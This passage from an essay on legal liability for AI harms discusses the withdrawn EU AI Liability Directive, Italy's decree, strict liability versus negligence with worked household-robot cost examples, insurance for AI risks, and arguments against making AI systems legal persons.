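The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It could have helped people like the nurse, whose losses the product rules exclude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on the national laws of 27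 countries.

Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for how companies build and use AI systems and lets authorities penalise companies that break them. It can't replace a liability law because it doesn't create a general right to claim compensation.

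Italy has adopted some similar rules on its own. A decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. A victim in Italy may therefore have a better chance of compensation than someone who suffered the same harm in a neighbouring country.

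### Does strict liability deter useful systems?

Businesses often object that liability makes companies abandon useful products, and the Tesla verdict has drawn arguments from interested parties on both sides. The US Chamber of Commerce and other groups told the Eleventh Circuit that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

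Suppose a company has 100,000 household robots in use, and defects cause five serious injuries a year, each costing €200,000. If the company has to pay, this adds €10 a year to the cost of each robot, and some customers may decide that the robot isn't worth the extra money. Without liability, the five injured people bear the €1 million loss themselves.

Suppose a testing programme costs €300,000 a year and would prevent three of the five injuries. A strictly liable company gains by testing because it saves €600,000 in compensation, while a company that never pays compensation loses €300,000. Under negligence, the result depends on whether the victims can prove that a careful company would have run these tests.

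The objection is much stronger when a system prevents harm that nobody would have had to pay for, as the hospital's opaque model does by missing fewer cancers than the readable one. If courts treated every cancer it missed as a defect, its maker might withdraw it, and patients would be worse off. Under the directive, a missed cancer isn't automatically a defect, because a product can make mistakes and still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The critics will have a good point if judges compare such a system with a perfect doctor. Judges should instead compare it with the care that patients would otherwise get.

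### Who can afford to pay?

Insurance can turn a rare, ruinous bill into a regular cost. Five unrelated robot accidents a year are fairly easy to insure, because the number won't vary much. Self-learning products are harder to insure, because a company that sends a faulty update to all its robots could injure 500 people in a day and owe €100 million. Insurers may respond by capping their cover or excluding AI.

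A small company without insurance also has too little reason to be careful. Suppose it has €2 million in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing that €100 million disaster. The expected harm to other people is €100,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only €2,000. It would rather take the risk than spend €50,000 a year on prevention. If the law required it to insure the full amount, its annual premium would be at least about €100,000, and the insurer could offer a large discount for better testing.

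The directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance. It lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent, and the Commission must report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available. Countries that expect small firms to sell risky learning machines have a good reason to require insurance sooner.

Another proposal is to make the AI system itself a legal person that can own money and be sued. Its supporters point out that a company is a legal person too, although it has no feelings and can't go to prison. But a company has assets and is run by people who can change what it does. An AI system has only the money someone gives it. Suppose the maker of the robot dog registers each dog as a legal person with €10,000 in its account, and one causes an injury costing €400,000. The family would recover a fortieth of its loss,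 and the maker would keep the profits. If the tribunal had accepted Air Canada's argument, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot with no money.

Lawmakers could require each dog to carry €1 million of insurance, but that insurance would protect the family just as well if the dog had no legal status. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, quoted by the Rules Committee, warns that legal personality could let those who profit from AI escape liability for the harm it does. That is a strong reason to reject legal personality, at least while AI systems have no interests of their own that the law needs to protect.

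### Payment without blame

Strict liability is useful because it compensates people without settling who, if anyone, did wrong. A family with medical bills shouldn't have to wait for agreement on whether a programmer deserves blame for the dog's gallop. Courts can still condemn bad conduct, as the Florida jury did by awarding punitive damages.

But if the maker's insurer pays the family before the case reaches court, nobody may ever have to explain why the dog had no speed limit. Kiener would say the maker still owes the family that explanation, even if it wasn't at fault. The family could make an explanation a condition of the settlement, but they may not feel able to insist if they urgently need the money.
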